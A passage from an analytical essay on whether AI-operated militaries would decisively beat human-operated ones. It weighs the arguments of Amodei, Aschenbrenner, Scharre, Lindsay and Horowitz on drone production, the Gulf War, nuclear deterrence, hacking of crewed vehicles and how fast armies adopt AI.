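Most of these advantages would also be available to a force that had the same AI but kept people in control of its vehicles:

| Source of advantage | What AI would provide | Could a human-operated force with the same AI use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster research | Better weapons | Yes, unless they work too fast for people to control |
| Mass production | More weapons | Yes, until it runs out of operators |
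| Coordination | Many vehicles acting together | Partly, with software advising the operators |
| Cyberattack | Disabled enemy machines | Yes |

A country would need a very large number of drones before it ran out of operators. A pilot who flew ten one-way attack drones a day would use 3,650 a year, so about 274,000 pilots could use a billion in a year. If each pilot worked in a team of four, this would take 1.1 million people, which a large country could find. But they could fly only about 274,000 drones at once. Software would remove that limit, and Scharre expects automation to lead to attacks by thousands of drones and missiles at a time, which defenders could counter only by automating their own weapons.

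The drone army Amodei imagines has a similar problem with computers. It would have up to billions of drones "locally controlled by powerful AI", but he expects the computers that train such an AI to run only millions of copies. If five million copies controlled a billion drones, each copy would have to control 200. Unless the drones carried the computers, they would depend on links that an enemy could jam. Simpler software on board would avoid this, but the drones could then fly only as well as that software allowed.

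### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead of 20 to 30 years matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. According to *Situational Awareness*, Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and the coalition lost 31, an exchange ratio of nearly 100 to 1, which is high enough to call Iraq defenceless by almost any standard.

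The ground war, however, followed more than a month of bombing, and Aschenbrenner himself lists the coalition's other advantages, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better fighters, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The war is good evidence that much better weapons can produce a rout, but because people operated the tanks and aircraft on both sides, it is not evidence that AI would beat a person in the same vehicle.

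Technology was probably not the only cause. If Biddle is right that Iraqi mistakes contributed, the same technological lead would help less against a better army.

Armies also adapt as weapons change. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay concedes that a swarm of AI-operated drones might quickly defeat a company of today's soldiers. But he doubts that soldiers would still fight as they do today by the time such swarms existed. He thinks contests as lopsided as the Spanish conquest of Mexico are rare. Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that the lead he describes would open within a year or two, before other armies had time to change.

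### Can drones counter drones?

Amodei argues that defending a country with its own drones "will only be possible with comparably powerful AI", because a country without it could not match the quality or quantity of its enemy's drones.

Some defences in Ukraine, such as nets and armour, need no AI. But they mostly help an army survive, and powerful AI would presumably look for ways around them. Amodei's "only" therefore seems too strong for a country that wants to hold out, though plausible for one that wants to win.

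Amodei's reply also shifts the question to which countries have powerful AI. Suppose two countries have it, and one lets software fly its drones while the other uses the AI for research and keeps human pilots. His argument doesn't show that the first would win. If only one country has it, that country might win even with human pilots.

Amodei worries that a lead in AI would grow, because each generation of AI can help build the next. Aschenbrenner shares this worry but also thinks China could erase an American lead by theft. In 2024 he judged security at American AI companies so poor that a foreign government could steal their methods or even a finished AI. The easier AI is to steal, the less likely one side is to face it without comparable AI of its own.

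### From research to factories

A country that leads in AI gains a military advantage only after it has tested and built the weapons. Suppose a new fighter takes ten years to enter service, with four for design, three for testing, and three for building the factory and the first aircraft. AI that made design ten times as fast would cut the total only to 6.4 years. To compress a century of weapons development into a decade, AI would have to speed up testing and construction about as much as design.

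Amodei accepts that the physical world may limit how fast powerful AI can act, and that many of its effects on society may come a few years after the AI itself. Aschenbrenner thinks robotics might cause "a few years of delay" but no more, because superintelligent AIs would solve the remaining problems. Even so, if the delay were three years and the leader were two years ahead, its rival would have superintelligence a year before the leader had its robot factories. The rival would still be behind, but it would have time to copy designs, prepare defences or threaten war. Aschenbrenner's answer is that hacking and smaller swarms might be decisive before the factories are ready.

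Production of small drones can grow very fast even without such AI. Ukraine's output doubled roughly every four months between 2022 and 2025, when it reached 4.5 million a year. Reaching a billion a year would take almost eight further doublings, or about two and a half years at the same pace. But Ukraine started from almost nothing and could buy motors, batteries and chips that other countries already made. Making a billion drones a year would also require new factories for the parts. If output doubled only once a year, reaching a billion would take nearly eight years.

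Fighters and warships would take longer to replace, so new designs would at first make up a small part of any force. Suppose a country with 100 fighters replaces 20 of them with aircraft ten times as effective. If losses fall evenly on both types, Lanchester's square law implies that an enemy could match the mixed force with about 170 old fighters. If the country replaced all 100, the enemy would need about 320.

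### Nuclear deterrence

A country losing every conventional battle could still threaten to use any nuclear weapons it had. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both doubt that this threat would be enough.

Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground. Robot factories might then build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. Amodei adds that AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect a launch. He is less certain than Aschenbrenner and acknowledges that perhaps none of this is feasible.

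Scharre calls a disarming first strike "super unlikely". The attacker would have to destroy all or almost all of the weapons and have missile defences that could stop the last one or two. It would also have to know where every submarine and mobile launcher was at the same moment.

The numbers support him. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear missiles and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one before launch. If the chances are independent, at least one missile survives 87% of the time. If the attacker can also intercept 90% of the survivors, the chance that at least one reaches its target is still 18%. To bring that chance below 1%, the attacker would need, for example, a 99.9% chance of destroying each missile and a 95% chance of intercepting each survivor, on its first attempt and without a realistic rehearsal.

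The assumption of independence would be wrong if a single method, such as cutting off the order to launch, disabled every missile at once. Scharre was also discussing better surveillance and precise weapons, not superintelligence, so he doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner. But Aschenbrenner suggests possibilities without working out a method, and one of them, switching off all nuclear weapons remotely, relies on undiscovered science.

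An attacker might not need to destroy the defender's nuclear weapons if it could avoid provoking their use. Amodei suggests that a drone invasion might seem less severe than a nuclear attack, so the attacker might gamble that the defender would not retaliate. Takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to respond. These seem to be stronger objections to relying on deterrence than a disarming strike, because they require no new technology for finding submarines. Deterrence may protect a country from conquest, but it would do little to protect individual human-operated ships or aircraft, because hardly any government would start a nuclear war over losing some of them.

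Scharre worries more that a government might merely believe its weapons had become vulnerable. It could then build more of them or, in a crisis, launch early. He thinks advances in American technology, such as drones and satellites, are probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

### Attacking the software of crewed ships and aircraft

Crewed vehicles also depend on software. An F-16 is unstable by design and cannot fly without its computers, and a modern warship uses software to find targets and fire its missiles. An attacker who could disable that software might win without a fight, no matter how good the crew was.

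Hackers have reached isolated machines before. Scharre cites Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which sabotaged the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. It spread through networks with no internet connection and worked without its makers' control. He also notes that Russian cyberattacks have taken down some of Ukraine's digital infrastructure in seconds. Amodei reports that AI-led cyberattacks have already occurred, including some for state espionage.

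None of these attacks disabled a fighter or a warship in battle. To do so, an attacker would have to find a flaw in equipment that it may be unable to buy or practise on. It would then have to get its code aboard, perhaps through a supplier or a maintenance computer, reach the systems that matter, stay hidden through tests and updates, and act at the right moment. If each of the five steps had an independent 50% chance of success, the attack would work about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it would work about 59% of the time, so AI that was somewhat better at every step could make success much more likely. Taking control of a fighter or warship would be harder than disabling it, because the attacker would also need a way to send it commands.

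Amodei has some hope that defenders can keep up in cyberspace if they invest enough, but he also thinks whoever had the most powerful AI could probably break into any computer system. That again makes unequal access to AI the main issue.

An AI-operated force could be more exposed to hacking than a crewed one. It has more software to attack, and if every drone runs the same program, one flaw might disable them all. A ship's crew can sometimes steer by hand, restart a failed system or disconnect a suspicious one. A crewless ship would have to detect and repair the damage with software that the attacker may already have altered. Other countries therefore have reason to fear the hacking ability of a country with better AI, but this doesn't justify taking the crews off their own ships.

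### Data, judgement and institutions

Lindsay doubts that automated armies would work well. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and argues that AI has made only prediction much easier. A weather program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Companies can supply the data and judgement that AI needs because they work under stable rules and repeat the same tasks many times. But wars are rare, the enemy tries to be unpredictable, and governments often disagree about what they want.

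His main historical example is the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, known as Star Wars. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought its software could never be reliable. The programme's designers could not know what decoys the Soviet Union would use, and could not test the system realistically before a war. Military programmers often fix faults in the field, and some flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

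Lindsay also sees a contradiction in the idea that AI will speed up war. Machine learning works best when conditions change slowly, so a faster-changing battlefield would make it less reliable. He expects militaries that adopt AI to need more people to manage it, and thinks its best uses will be in administration, logistics and intelligence.

AI has progressed a great deal since he called general AI "still just science fiction" in 2023. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to solve open mathematical problems and that some of the best engineers he knew handed it almost all their coding. He cited an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, one of his company's models, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Newer models have passed that level. A writer for War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that military research should assume human intuition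 has no inherent advantage over AI, since the brain is "made of meat" and not magic.

This progress weakens Lindsay's point about judgement more than his point about data. The best tool's success in the DASH 3 planning experiment suggests that software can both predict and weigh options, but its developers first had to reorganise the data, as Lindsay would expect. Software may also still lack local knowledge. In Scharre's example, it could learn to tell whether a man in an alley is holding a rifle or a rake, but whether he is an enemy depends on the area, because civilians there may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits. A more intelligent system would be better at interpreting such facts, but someone or something would still have to collect them.

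### How fast militaries adopt AI

Like Scharre, the political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks that how a military uses a technology usually matters more than the technology itself. His example in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) is the aircraft carrier. The British built the first one in 1918 but saw it mainly as a source of spotter planes for their battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed war at sea.

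Horowitz expects AI to spread quickly if militaries can adapt commercial products, which would limit the advantage of being first. If military AI needs secret research or enormous computing power, the leaders could keep their advantage longer. Aschenbrenner's forecasts fit the second case, since he expected the largest computer clusters for training AI to cost hundreds of billions of dollars each by 2028, which few countries could afford.

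Horowitz was writing only about AI for narrow tasks, and some of the forecasts he relied on look out of date, such as surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a bestseller by 2049. His point about organisations has held up better, but the pressure of war can speed up adoption, as it has with AI-guided drones in Ukraine. Militaries at peace don't have that pressure. If a military took five years to reorganise around its new weapons, a two-year lead in AI would be worth much less than Aschenbrenner supposes.

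### How soon combat could outrun people

Scharre predicts that the next five to ten years will bring more drones with a little more autonomy and a few isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Small swarms might follow in 15 to 20 years. He expects large-scale combat to start to exceed human speed in perhaps 30 or 40 years. His think tank, CNAS, describes this change more urgently in its introduction to the interview, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), writing that "we are hurtling toward" it.

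He thinks slow adoption is the biggest obstacle, partly because of professional identity. US Air Force drone pilots wear flight suits even though they work on the ground. The Army, which cares less about pilots, calls its people operators and was quicker to automate take-off and landing, although it bought nearly the same aircraft from the same company.

Parts of Scharre's timetable already look too slow, given reports from Ukraine of drones that coordinate their attacks or choose their own targets. He admits that AI keeps surprising him and that some things he expected by 2040 are happening now. He expects people to hand over control much sooner in cyberspace, because attacks there move at the speed of computers.

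He argues more convincingly about physical limits, which he expects to make even a very fast invasion take days. He complains that many writers treat superintelligence as magic that can build robot factories without explaining how. Aschenbrenner does estimate the delay, but his estimate depends on AI speeding up factories and tests as well as research. If he is right, the time between designing a weapon and mass-producing it should fall sharply within a few years of AI taking over most AI research. If that time hardly changes, Scharre's timeline of decades will look more realistic.
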